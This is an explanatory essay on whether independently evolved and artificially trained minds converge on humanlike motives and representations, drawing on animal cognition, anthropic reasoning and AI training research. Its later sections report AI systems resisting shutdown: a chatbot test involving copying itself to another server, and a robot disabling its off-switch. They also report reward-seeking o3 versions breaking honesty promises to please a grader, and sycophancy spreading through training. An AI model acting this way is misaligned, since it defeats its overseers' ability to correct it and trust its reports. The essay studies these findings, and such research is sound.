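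The same social animals can be very violent. Bottlenose dolphins off Scotland batter harbour porpoises to death without eating them. In the 1990s, Ian Patterson and colleagues examined the bodies of eight young dolphin calves from the same waters and concluded that other dolphins had killed five of them. Killing a calf may benefit a male if the mother becomes ready to breed again sooner. In Shark Bay, Australia, pairs and trios of males cooperate for years to herd females and keep them from leaving, and several such teams join forces against rival alliances. These males depend on one another and spend much of their time in friendly contact, and one function of their friendship is to coerce females.

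### Solitary and social intelligence compared

Cephalopods can solve problems flexibly, remember particular meals, wait for better food and deceive rivals. They evolved these abilities without forming lasting relationships, so these abilities, at least, do not require a society. Of the two groups, only cetaceans are known to learn rule-governed combinations of signs and to pass down songs. However, nobody has tried as hard to teach signs to an octopus, and octopuses never meet their parents, so they have little chance to inherit a tradition.

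Cephalopods and cetaceans both seek food, safety and mates, and both seem to explore and play. But there is good evidence only in cetaceans for attachment to particular companions, care for young after birth, joint defence of the vulnerable, and long-term alliances to control others. If social life explains this difference, it produces loyalty within a group more reliably than general kindness.

But cetaceans are mammals, and their ancestors fed and protected their young before they entered the sea. Their attachments may come from that inheritance as much as from the societies they later formed. Crows that bond with their mates are better evidence that attachment evolved convergently, because birds and mammals probably evolved parental care separately. Researchers know very little about the motives of cephalopods or cetaceans. The main experiments used six cuttlefish, four octopuses and two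 dolphins, and most reports of cetaceans helping or harming one another come from chance observations.

The larger Pacific striped octopus would be useful for testing whether living together can create attachment even in an animal whose ancestors never raised their young. Evidence for this would be that mates sharing a den recognise each other, prefer each other to strangers and help each other even when it leaves them worse off, while closely related solitary species do none of this.

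## What repeated evolution can and cannot show

We can't rerun evolution to see whether intelligence appears again, so biologists look for similar traits that evolved separately on Earth. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, argue that such cases can serve as natural experiments, though they can mislead. Ant mimicry has evolved more than 70 times in insects and spiders, but only because there were ants to mimic, so its frequency is almost no evidence about life elsewhere. Vessels that carry water have evolved much less often, yet they are better evidence of a general rule, because the physics of moving water is the same everywhere.

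What we can infer from a convergence also depends on how precisely we describe it. Squid and sharks both have streamlined bodies, so fast swimmers on another world would probably have them too. Dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs resemble each other much more closely, but both are vertebrates, and a resemblance that close may require a vertebrate's body. Words like "planning" and "memory" are as broad as "streamlined", so finding planning in several lineages is little evidence of what form it would take in another mind.

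### Why our own intelligence is not evidence

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found a gap in this argument. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who considers the question lives on a planet where it evolved. We would therefore find that intelligence had evolved on our own planet however unlikely it was. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because we can only observe situations that contain observers.

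Traits outside our own line of descent are more informative, because we could have evolved without them. Shulman and Bostrom's example is echolocation. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of the planets with observers like us, and we then discover that Earth has it. The odds that it is common become

(1/1) × (1/0.01) = 100

or 100 to 1. The first fraction is the odds we started with, and the second compares the chances of making this discovery under the two hypotheses. For human-level intelligence, the second fraction would be 1/1, because observers are certain to find it in their own past under either hypothesis. The odds would stay where they were.

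This calculation treats us as a random sample of observers, a rule called the Self-Sampling Assumption. Under a rival rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, we should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails. Someone who knows only this and that they exist should think heads and tails equally likely under the first rule, but tails 100 times as likely as heads under the second. Under the second rule, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no data, so they also consider what evidence from animals can show under the first rule.

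The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved complex learning, memory and tool use from that starting point, and none of them is our ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that it probably didn't take extraordinary luck for brains like these to evolve from simple nervous systems.

Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion is about how hard intelligence is to produce, not how alike intelligent minds are. Intelligence could be easy to produce because it can take so many forms. Lineweaver's *Paleontological Tests* (2007) quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought there might be many evolutionary routes to intelligence, "each unlikely", that together made it fairly probable. If those routes led to different kinds of mind, intelligence would be common and minds would vary widely. Shulman and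 Bostrom also warn that a clever animal may think in ways that evolution could not easily extend to human-level intelligence. They compare such an animal to a chess program, which can beat any human at chess with methods that are hard to adapt to other tasks.

### What the lineages inherited

Lineweaver, an astronomer, doubts that these origins were independent enough to tell us about life elsewhere. He estimates that the animals that evolved eyes separately shared about 3.5 billion years of evolution before their lineages split about 500 million years ago, so they have been independent for only about 12% of their history. They inherited the same biochemistry and many of the same genes, which Lineweaver compares to a limited set of switches. If thousands of species keep flipping the same switches, some will end up alike, even if nothing in nature generally favours the result. The same argument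 applies to the large brains of dolphins and humans.

An observation selection effect can make this problem worse. Suppose that the wormlike ancestor's nervous system had a rare feature that made intelligence easy to evolve, and that only one planet in a billion has animals with this feature. Almost all observers would live on those planets. They would see clever birds and molluscs and conclude that intelligence evolves easily, though on nearly every other planet it doesn't. Repeated origins can show how easily intelligence evolved after the common ancestor, but not how rare the ancestor's nervous system was.

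Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* lists three explanations that fit the animal evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, there may be a very difficult step between crow and human intelligence, or the ancestral brain may have been unusually easy to extend.

Powell and Mariscal give a partial reply to the worry about shared ancestry. In their view, a shared gene weakens a case of convergence only if it causes the resemblance and could easily have been different. The shared eye gene *Pax6*, for example, does not determine the layout of the lens and retina, so it cannot explain why camera eyes look alike. They also argue that a feature that evolved only once is not necessarily a fluke, since it may be the only feature that can perform its function.

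Lineweaver's 12% is also a poor measure of independence, because it counts every year equally. For most of those 3.5 billion years, our ancestors were single cells, which had no brains to pass on. Barton and Barrett point out that complex, centralised brains evolved separately in vertebrates and their relatives, in arthropods such as insects, and in cephalopods, and that these are also the lineages with complex movement. This suggests that such brains generally evolve because an animal with many moving parts has to coordinate them.

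The reply works better for centralised brains than for the neurons that make them up, because the animals' common ancestor already had neurons. Animal evidence can therefore show what neurons tend to produce when evolution puts them to similar uses, but not whether minds made of something else would turn out the same way.

### Who chooses the tests

Barton and Barrett object to calling crows "feathered apes" and point out that nobody asks whether humans are wingless crows. Researchers who look only for human abilities in animals will miss many of the ways animals differ from us.

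Suppose psychologists study 15 human abilities, and a bird has 10 of them along with 30 that humans lack. On tests of the 15 human abilities, the bird would score 10 out of 15, or 67%, and seem very similar to us. On tests of the bird's 40 abilities, a human would score only 10 out of 40, or 25%. Both scores are correct, but neither is a neutral measure of how similar the two minds are.

Lineweaver finds a similar bias in how people read the fossil record. Sagan and the astronomer Frank Drake, a pioneer of the search for alien radio signals, saw a general trend towards larger brains. The main evidence was a graph of brain size, relative to body size, over 200 million years. Lineweaver thinks people chose to plot brain size because it is what humans excel at. He drew a rough graph of relative nose length, which seems to show evolution advancing steadily towards the elephant. Most of that trend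 disappears if we leave out the line that leads to elephants. Similarly, most lineages that split from ours kept brains of about the same relative size, although relative brain size increased in birds and dolphins.

*Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020) argues that researchers overrate humanlike skills. Many species are exceptionally good at one kind of task and poor at others, so finding one humanlike skill is weak evidence that an animal has the rest.

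But choosing a test doesn't determine its result. For example, researchers have often tested whether animals can find hidden food by following a pointing human finger. Apes and most other species can't do this reliably unless they are domesticated or have had a lot of experience with people. Human-centred tests can also make animals seem less like us than they are. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* explains that apes compete for food, so an ape has little reason to expect anyone to tell it where food is. It may fail the test even if it could understand a gesture that mattered to it. Pepperberg adds that tests of more complex thinking mostly come from tasks for human adults or children, which favour subjects with language.

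Vonk (2020) reports that many researchers now accept the need to rely less on tests of familiar human abilities. Until they do, the bias toward such tests is a good reason to distrust general claims that crows or dolphins have minds like ours. It is a much weaker reason to doubt particular findings, such as a crow selecting the tool it will need later, because the motive for running a test doesn't change what the animal did.

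### Human-level intelligence evolved once

Lineweaver mainly argues against the idea that other species would evolve humanlike intelligence if they had the chance. He calls this the Planet of the Apes hypothesis, after the film in which other apes learn to talk, farm and shoot once human civilisation has collapsed. By humanlike intelligence he means the ability to build a radio telescope, because we could detect aliens who had one. Dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years, and octopuses have been evolving separately from us for far longer, but neither has built a radio telescope. Lineweaver argues that if such intelligence were generally useful, it should have evolved many times.

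Ernst Mayr had made a similar argument against Sagan, who thought that, other things being equal, it is better to be smart than stupid. Mayr replied that bacteria, fungi and plants had never become smart, and that among more than 28 major groups of animals, intelligence had evolved in only one, or perhaps two counting cephalopods. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) goes further, arguing that general intelligence has been one of the least successful strategies in the history of life, because the longest-surviving lineages do without it. These are good objections to the idea that evolution favours intelligence everywhere. They have little bearing on how much independently evolved minds resemble each other, because a trait can be rare and still take much the same form whenever it appears.

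Building a radio telescope is also a very demanding test of intelligence. Humans first built one in the twentieth century, though our ancestors had been about as intelligent for many thousands of years. Lineweaver acknowledges that an animal living underwater without hands might be unable to build a telescope, or uninterested in building one, however clever it was.

A single origin can also be explained without assuming that it was improbable. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, discuss the possibility that a trait looks unique only because every other lineage that had it has died out. They also propose that humans appeared late because Earth's surface was long unsuitable for us and for some of the earlier stages that led to us. Shulman and Bostrom add that the first species with advanced technology may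 prevent a second from evolving. Humans have taken over the role of dominant tool-user and, in Shulman and Bostrom's view, caused the extinction of all other hominids. If other intelligent species usually do the same, most will find themselves alone even if intelligence evolves easily.

The timing of evolution gives another clue. The physicist Brandon Carter suggested in 1983 that our history may include one or more hard steps, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. To show how such steps would look to the survivors, the economist Robin Hanson described people who have one hour to pick several locks in a row. Some locks take an hour on average and others take 100 hours, so nearly everyone fails. The few who succeed spend about the same time on each hard lock and have about that much time left at the end.

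Hanson used an estimate that Earth will remain habitable for about another 1.1 billion years, so hard steps should have been very roughly that far apart. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there was probably at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This makes it unlikely that human intelligence required a long run of lucky accidents after that split. Yet one hard step would be enough to make minds like ours extremely rare. Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps, though they don't claim to have disproved the model.

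Even if human-level intelligence turned out to be easy to evolve, we would have only one example of it. Other hominids would hardly count as a second example, because they inherited most of what they shared with us from common ancestors. We therefore can't tell which features of human thought other minds at our level would share.

### Intelligence or social life

Inferring motives from animals has a more basic problem. Most of the clever species that people compare with us are also social, and all of them evolved. Even if every clever social species formed attachments to particular companions, the cause would be unclear. Attachment might follow from intelligence itself, so that any sufficiently clever mind would develop it, or it might have evolved in social animals because those with reliable companions left more young.

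Both explanations predict attachment in crows, apes and dolphins. Suppose each gives a clever social species a 90% chance of forming attachments, and we start with even odds between the two explanations. Each such species found to form attachments multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9, or 1, so they stay even however many we find. A clever solitary species would be much more useful, because if attachment comes from social life, such a species might have only a 10% chance of forming attachments, perhaps for some unrelated reason.

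| What researchers find | Chance if attachment comes from intelligence | Chance if it comes from evolved social life | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment in one clever social species | 90% | 90% | Even |
| Attachment in all of ten such species | 35% | 35% | Even |
| Attachment in one clever solitary species | 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 for intelligence |
| No attachment in one clever solitary species | 10% | 90% | 9 to 1 for social life |

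The ten social species are still good evidence that attachment is not just a human quirk. If the human-quirk hypothesis gave each species only a 10% chance of attachment, and the species were independent, finding attachment in all ten would count against that hypothesis by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. Convergence may seem so persuasive because it can show very strongly that a motive is not peculiar to humans, and people can easily assume that the motive must then belong to intelligence in general.

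A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Birds and mammals independently evolved intelligence* makes this kind of inference about benevolence. The commenter looks for kinds of benevolence that evolved separately in humans and other animals, and proposes that whatever they have in common is probably "algorithmically simple". That may be true, but evolution could have found a simple form of benevolence because social animals needed one. Its simplicity would make it easier to build into an AI system, but would not by itself lead the system to develop it unprompted.

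In a 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Rachell Powell described a similar mistake as the "bundling fallacy", in which people see a set of traits occur together in one kind of animal and expect to find the whole set elsewhere. In the film *Arrival*, for instance, the intelligent aliens have bodies like those of octopuses or cuttlefish, as if intelligence and that kind of body went together. Intelligence and affection for companions may likewise seem inseparable only because we have met so few minds that have one without the other.

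Cephalopods are the best natural test of whether attachment comes from social life or from intelligence. Most octopuses are clever and solitary, and they seem to lack attachments, which favours the social explanation, though researchers have hardly looked for them. Less intelligent social animals provide a more limited test. If sheep form attachments, then attachment doesn't require much intelligence, but great intelligence might still be enough to produce it without social life.

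Even a perfectly solitary octopus could not show for every motive whether intelligence produces it, because the octopus is also a product of evolution. If it explores for the sake of exploring, or tries to stay alive as an end in itself, it may do so because it is intelligent or because it evolved. To separate those explanations, researchers would need an intelligent mind that didn't evolve. AI systems are the only candidates so far, and a humanlike motive in one would be good evidence that intelligence produces that motive only if the system had not picked it up from people.

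## Whether AI training creates pressures toward humanlike motives

An AI system could acquire humanlike motives without copying them from humans if its training resembled evolution closely enough. Some of the pressures that shaped animals have counterparts in training or in the market for AI, though people on both sides of the debate often assume that none do. Other pressures have little or no counterpart.

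| Pressure on animals | Motives it probably favoured | Closest counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Fear of predators and injury | Developers drop models that perform badly or that few people use |
| Reproduction | Desire for mates, care for young | Companies run more copies of successful models and build new models from them |
| Kinship | Loyalty to relatives | Copies of a model are identical, but training often scores each one alone |
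| Repeated dealings with equals | Friendship, gratitude, resentment | Some researchers train agents in groups, but chatbots mostly deal with people |
| Scarce energy | Hunger, economy of effort | Computing costs money, so developers prefer cheaper systems |

A counterpart to survival need not produce a wish to survive. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a "lineage", a population of copies that all follow the same policy. People keep the copies whose actions they reward and discard the others. Suppose the copies are assistants that can either send a document or withhold it, and that people want it sent 70% of the time. All the copies face the same situation at once, so a lineage that always sends will die out the first time people want the document withheld. If a fraction *f* of the copies send it, and each surviving copy is replaced by *m* new ones, the lineage's long-run growth rate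 is

0.7 ln(*mf*) + 0.3 ln(*m*(1 − *f*))

which is highest when *f* = 0.7. Selection therefore favours a lineage whose behaviour varies in proportion to what people reward. None of its copies needs to fear being discarded, or even to know that it could happen.

Copies of a language model may not help each other as close relatives do, even though the copies are identical. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has and *r* measures how closely they are related (1/2 for full siblings). By analogy, *r* is 1 for two copies of a model, which would suggest extreme loyalty, but the rule depends on the relative's offspring carrying the same gene. If training scores each copy only on its own answers, it discourages help that lowers the helper's score. Developers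 could reverse this by scoring the copies as a team.

### Dominance and kindness

In 2019 the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that we need not fear an AI takeover, because training differs from evolution. Their *Scientific American* article, "Don't Fear the Terminator", compares intelligence to horns or claws, which help an animal to fight without making it want to. In their account, we associate intelligence with dominance because our ancestors used their intelligence to gain status and so have more children. AI systems never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador saw no reason for them to have a survival instinct or a desire to rule.

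They cite elephants as evidence for this. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. The sexes presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so this difference is good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't make an animal seek dominance. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued similarly in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that human reasoning comes with a desire to dominate rivals because evolution is competitive, and that we shouldn't mistake this trait of one primate for a trait of intelligence itself.

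The argument that an AI has no evolved reason to seek dominance, because it never fought rivals for mates, also removes the usual reasons to expect kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to lack sympathy because it never raised a child or depended on a friend.

An AI that inherited neither a desire for power nor concern for others might still seek power, because control over resources helps achieve almost any final goal. Treating people well is useful mainly while they can help or retaliate, so the AI might stop being considerate once they became too weak to matter to its plans.

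Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version of this reply, "You can’t fetch coffee if you’re dead." Suppose a robot earns 1 point for delivering coffee, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone. If it can disable the switch and lose only 0.01 points, its expected score rises to 0.99, so it will disable the switch even without any fear of death. In an online debate after the article appeared, LeCun answered that competent designers would add safeguards to the machine's objective. A penalty of 0.1 for touching the switch would change the robot's choice, but the designers would also have to penalise other ways of avoiding shutdown, such as hiding from the person who wants to press the switch. Adding a penalty reliably is even harder when training,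 rather than a programmer, determines the machine's goals.

Maarten Boudry, the philosopher who wrote the Quillette article, thinks this reply depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. The robot example does assume an agent that compares plans by their expected score, which a trained network may not do.

Experiments on existing models haven't settled the matter. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a test that neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had summed up by saying that AI systems "want to survive like we do". Researchers had told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. They then showed it an email saying that the company no longer supported that goal and was shutting the chatbot down, and explaining how it might copy itself to another server. When the reporter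 asked Hinton about a survival instinct, he answered in terms of subgoals. On that explanation, the chatbot does not want to survive like we do, because its survival would matter only as a means to its assigned goal. The test also can't show how often a model would think of copying itself unprompted, because the instructions strongly suggested it.

### Hendrycks on competition as natural selection

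In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems do undergo natural selection. He used three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since developers build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that succeed.

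Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish traits. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will tend to do better and spread. Similarly, an AI that is easy to turn off is less likely to remain in use than one so entangled with a business that turning it off would be costly. Competition also pushes companies and armies to hand decisions to AIs and supervise them less, because those that don't will fall behind. Eventually AIs might design their own successors, and people would have little influence over which traits were selected.

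Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean only that a trait helps a system spread at others' expense. He compares selfish AIs to the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass so that a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke has no ill will towards the ant. An entangled AI might likewise stay in use without wanting to. If Hendrycks is right, competition could make AI dangerous without giving it anything like human ambition.

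Hendrycks's three conditions show that selection is taking place, but not which traits it favours. He uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, and the successful browsers spread mostly by becoming more useful. His prediction that AIs will be selfish therefore also depends on the claim that selfish AIs will beat helpful ones in the market.

Boudry and Friederich reject that step in *The Selfish Machine*. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian, and argue that evolution is less Darwinian when someone directs it. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs*, Boudry suggests domestication as a better analogy. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and could select AIs for helpfulness in the same way, even in a highly competitive market.

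The domestication analogy is a good reply as long as people do the choosing and can see what they are choosing. A dog breeder can observe an animal for years, and the dog doesn't know what the breeder is looking for, but an AI system may behave well because it has learned what its developers check. Hendrycks lists merely seeming useful as one of the traits that could help an AI spread. If AIs came to design other AIs with little supervision, the process would no longer be much like domestication.

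Charles Darwin observed that breeders who select for one trait in an animal will almost certainly change others unintentionally, because traits are correlated. Researchers have recently measured the same effect in AI training.

### How unrewarded traits spread

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that reinforcement learning obeys the Price equation, which biologists use to work out how far a population's average for some trait shifts between generations. Let *s* be how strongly an answer shows some trait, such as flattery, and let ω be how many times more likely the model is to give that answer after a training step than before it. If the trait score of each answer stays the same, the average level *T* of the trait changes by

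Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. For example, suppose half of a model's answers are flattering. If a training step makes every flattering answer 1.1 times as likely and every other answer 0.9 times as likely, the covariance is 0.05, and flattery rises from 50% to 55%. The reward need not be for flattery. It is enough that flattering answers happen to score well for some other reason.

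Soubki and colleagues first tested this in a small artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They rewarded only quality, but made an irrelevant trait more common among either the good answers or the bad ones. Training increased the trait when it was more common among the good answers and reduced it when it was more common among the bad ones. When no answer had the trait, training couldn't create it.

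They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer. Across versions of the experiment, the share of correct suggestions ranged from 10% to 90%. The model was rewarded only for correct answers, but when most suggestions are right, answers that follow them usually score well, so training may strengthen the habit of agreeing. To measure this habit, they gave the model 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions and recorded how far its answers moved with the suggestion. The Price equation closely matched the changes they observed. This tendency to follow suggestions could grow without the model having any desire to please.

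*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a similar equation from population genetics to predict how a language model's behaviours change during reinforcement learning. The equation predicts the change in a behaviour's log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is how often the behaviour occurs, from how much better it scores than the alternatives. If this advantage is constant, a behaviour takes as long to go from 1% of answers to 50% as from 50% to 99%. The developers set the equation's learning constant from a single training run and compared its predictions with the results of 318 runs. A behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped predict its frequency afterwards, but the training could change it greatly.

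These studies allow a more exact comparison with evolution than Hendrycks could make in 2023, but they also show its limits. Selection among animals acts on variation from random mutation, whereas reinforcement learning on a language model starts with behaviours that the model largely learned from human text. When a humanlike trait spreads in training, the model may therefore have first copied it from that text, and selection may only have made it more common.

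### Rewards for novelty

Some researchers have deliberately built a counterpart of curiosity into their systems. Ordinary reinforcement learning works badly when rewards are rare, because an agent that never stumbles on a reward has nothing to learn from. An exploration bonus solves this by adding a small reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI calculated such a bonus with two networks. One, *g*, stays fixed at random settings. The other, *h*, learns to predict *g*'s output for every screen *x* that the agent sees. The bonus is the error

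‖*h*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)‖²

which is large for a new kind of screen and shrinks as the screen becomes familiar, rather as people lose interest in what they already know.

Burda and colleagues tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a player must do many things correctly before scoring any points. Their agent averaged 8,152 points with the bonus, compared with 2,497 for a similar agent without it and about 4,753 for human players. In other work, they put a television showing random images into a maze. This greatly slowed an agent that got its bonus for failing to predict what it would see next, because the images were always unpredictable and the agent learned nothing from them.

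Of the motives discussed here, curiosity comes closest by design to a human one. The agent receives a bonus for novelty whether or not it leads to points, and curiosity in animals may work in much the same way. But this is weak evidence that intelligence produces curiosity, because engineers added the bonus, and some took the idea from psychology. Agents without the bonus did much worse, which does support Dennett's notion of a good trick. The agent with the television shows how such a drive can differ from ours, since people soon tire of a screen full of static. An agent that calculated the value of information would ignore the static from the start.

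Exploration can also develop when an agent simply needs food. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents in ForageWorld, a simulated environment where the agents had to explore, remember patches of food and survive in arenas that varied between trials. The agents had no built-in planning system, but they learned to explore in an organised way, remembered several facts about each patch, and behaved as if they planned ahead. The researchers found similar behaviour in studies of insects and rodents.

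The agents learned from foraging, not from human text, so copying can't explain this result. That makes it better evidence of convergence than most results from chatbots. But the convergence was mainly in ability. Insects also forage well, so skilful foraging is weak evidence that an agent has anything like a human desire to discover things.

### Cooperation among artificial agents

Repeated dealings can make cooperation worthwhile even for an agent that cares only about its own reward. Suppose two agents each get 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while an agent that cheats a cooperative partner gets 5, and the cheated partner never cooperates again. If future rewards are discounted by γ per round, as in temporal difference learning, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ) and cheating at once is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is better whenever γ is above 0.5. When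 γ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and cheating is worth 14.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) points out that agents trained by reinforcement learning weigh future rewards, and that such models have reproduced patterns seen in experiments with people, but adds that other learning rules might reproduce them too. Even if people and machines learn to cooperate by the same rule, the machine need not like its partner. A better test of friendship would be whether the machine still cooperates when its partner can no longer reward or punish it.

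Copying others can be useful for similar reasons. *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning* (2022) describes 100 connected agents looking for good solutions to puzzles with 15 yes-or-no choices, where the value of each choice depended on seven others. The agents learned by trial and error when to copy one another. They reached an average payoff of 83.03, compared with 77.54 for the best fixed strategy tested. Human culture also depends on copying people who do well, but people imitate friends and heroes partly because they admire them or want to belong, whereas higher payoffs were enough for the agents to learn to copy.

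Language models can also settle on shared conventions. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli published experiments with groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents. In each round, two agents chose a name from a list, gaining points if they chose the same one and losing points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds and no information about the rest of the group, but a single name usually came to dominate. Groups could also develop a strong preference for particular names when individual agents had none.

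This closely resembles how people come to share a word or a greeting, and no central authority imposed the result. But the agents aimed for matching names because their instructions awarded points for matches, so the experiment shows how a group can agree but not why its members would want to. The models had also been trained on a great deal of text about human games and conventions, whereas the agents in ForageWorld and the puzzle experiment had no human text to draw on.

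### Seeking reward

Training may make an AI want the very thing it is selected for. Evolution mostly did not do this to animals, which rarely if ever have spreading their genes as their main ambition. Our ancestors had no concept of reproductive success, so selection for it produced desires for food, sex and company instead. A language model can know a great deal about its own training, so it might learn to aim directly at whatever earns reward.

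*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether versions of OpenAI's o3 wanted to please their grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers. The versions came from different stages of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A model with this motive usually behaves like one that wants to do what its developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents about what the grader and the developers preferred. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

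| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was therefore far more responsive to what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, versions from later in training also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers, while their preferences between other authorities changed little. Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained to cheat for reward. Beliefs about the grader shifted these versions' behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

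This is strong evidence about these models because the experiment changed their beliefs and measured the effect, instead of relying on what they said about themselves. The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why Olmo 3 did not show it.

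Varied training may encourage a model to seek reward. Paying attention to the grader can help in every kind of task, whereas a trick that works in only one of 100 kinds is reinforced only when that kind comes up. In a mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL* shows that more varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. If real training works this way, the pressure may be hard to avoid, because developers also use varied training to make models more generally useful. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

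A reward-seeking model can be compared with a student who writes whatever the examiner wants to read, but we don't know whether the model has a counterpart to the student's possible motives, such as enjoying praise, fearing failure or wanting a good job. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means, such as to avoid being modified. Models might also aim at things other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a broader class of AIs that pursue whatever causes training to select them. It distinguishes those that want a high score for a whole episode from those that want one for each action, and neither desire corresponds closely to a human one.

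Training can also favour kinder behaviour. OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as honesty and fairness in realistic situations improved models' behaviour on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training hadn't covered. The improvements persisted when testers tried to undo them. This counts against the claim that AI training has no counterpart to the pressures that made people kind. It is less informative about the models' motives, because a reward-seeking model that recognised the tests would also try to do well on them. Researchers could use Højmark and colleagues' method to check whether these models stay honest and fair after learning that the grader now rewards the opposite.

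## Whether artificial networks and brains arrive at the same representations

Even if training gives AI systems motives unlike ours, it might give them ways of representing the world that are similar to ours. Pope predicted that networks with similar training data would encode things similarly, but the experiment he relied on compared networks only with one another. Comparing networks with brains is a harder test, because brains are made of different material and learn differently.

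### How researchers compare a brain with a network

The units of an artificial network have no obvious counterparts among a brain's neurons, so researchers compare the two by checking which inputs produce similar activity within each. In a common method called representational similarity analysis, they show the same pictures to a person in a brain scanner and to a network, and record the pattern of activity that each picture produces. For every pair of pictures, they then calculate how much the two patterns differ, usually as 1 minus the correlation between them. This gives one list of differences for the brain and another for the network, and the score is the correlation between the two lists.

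Suppose the pictures show a dog, a wolf and a teapot. In the brain, the difference is 0.2 between dog and wolf, 0.9 between dog and teapot, and 0.8 between wolf and teapot. In the network, the differences are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9. The score is about 0.93, which is very high, although the teapot differs more from the dog in the brain and more from the wolf in the network. A high score means that the two systems group these pictures in roughly the same way, but they may reach that grouping by different steps and may disagree about other pictures.

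Another common method fits a formula that predicts brain activity from the network's activity, then tests the formula on new pictures. The formula can leave out most of what the network represents and use only the parts that improve its predictions. Good predictions therefore show that the network contains much of the information found in the brain region, but not that it uses the information in the same way.

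High scores may also be too easy to get. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people watching three-second videos. In most parts of the visual cortex, several networks with very different designs and training nearly tied for the highest score. By the prediction method, the best networks matched a person's brain at least as well as another person's brain did. Höfling and colleagues then also required a layer that resembles one brain region to resemble each of the other regions as much as the same region in another person's brain does. These patterns of resemblance were very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them.

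### Whether better networks are more like brains

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, looked for convergence on a much larger scale, comparing 630 networks with the brain activity of four people who had viewed thousands of photographs. The 594 vision models received the same photographs, and the 36 language models received human-written captions of them. Networks that did better on standard tests also tended to match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models.

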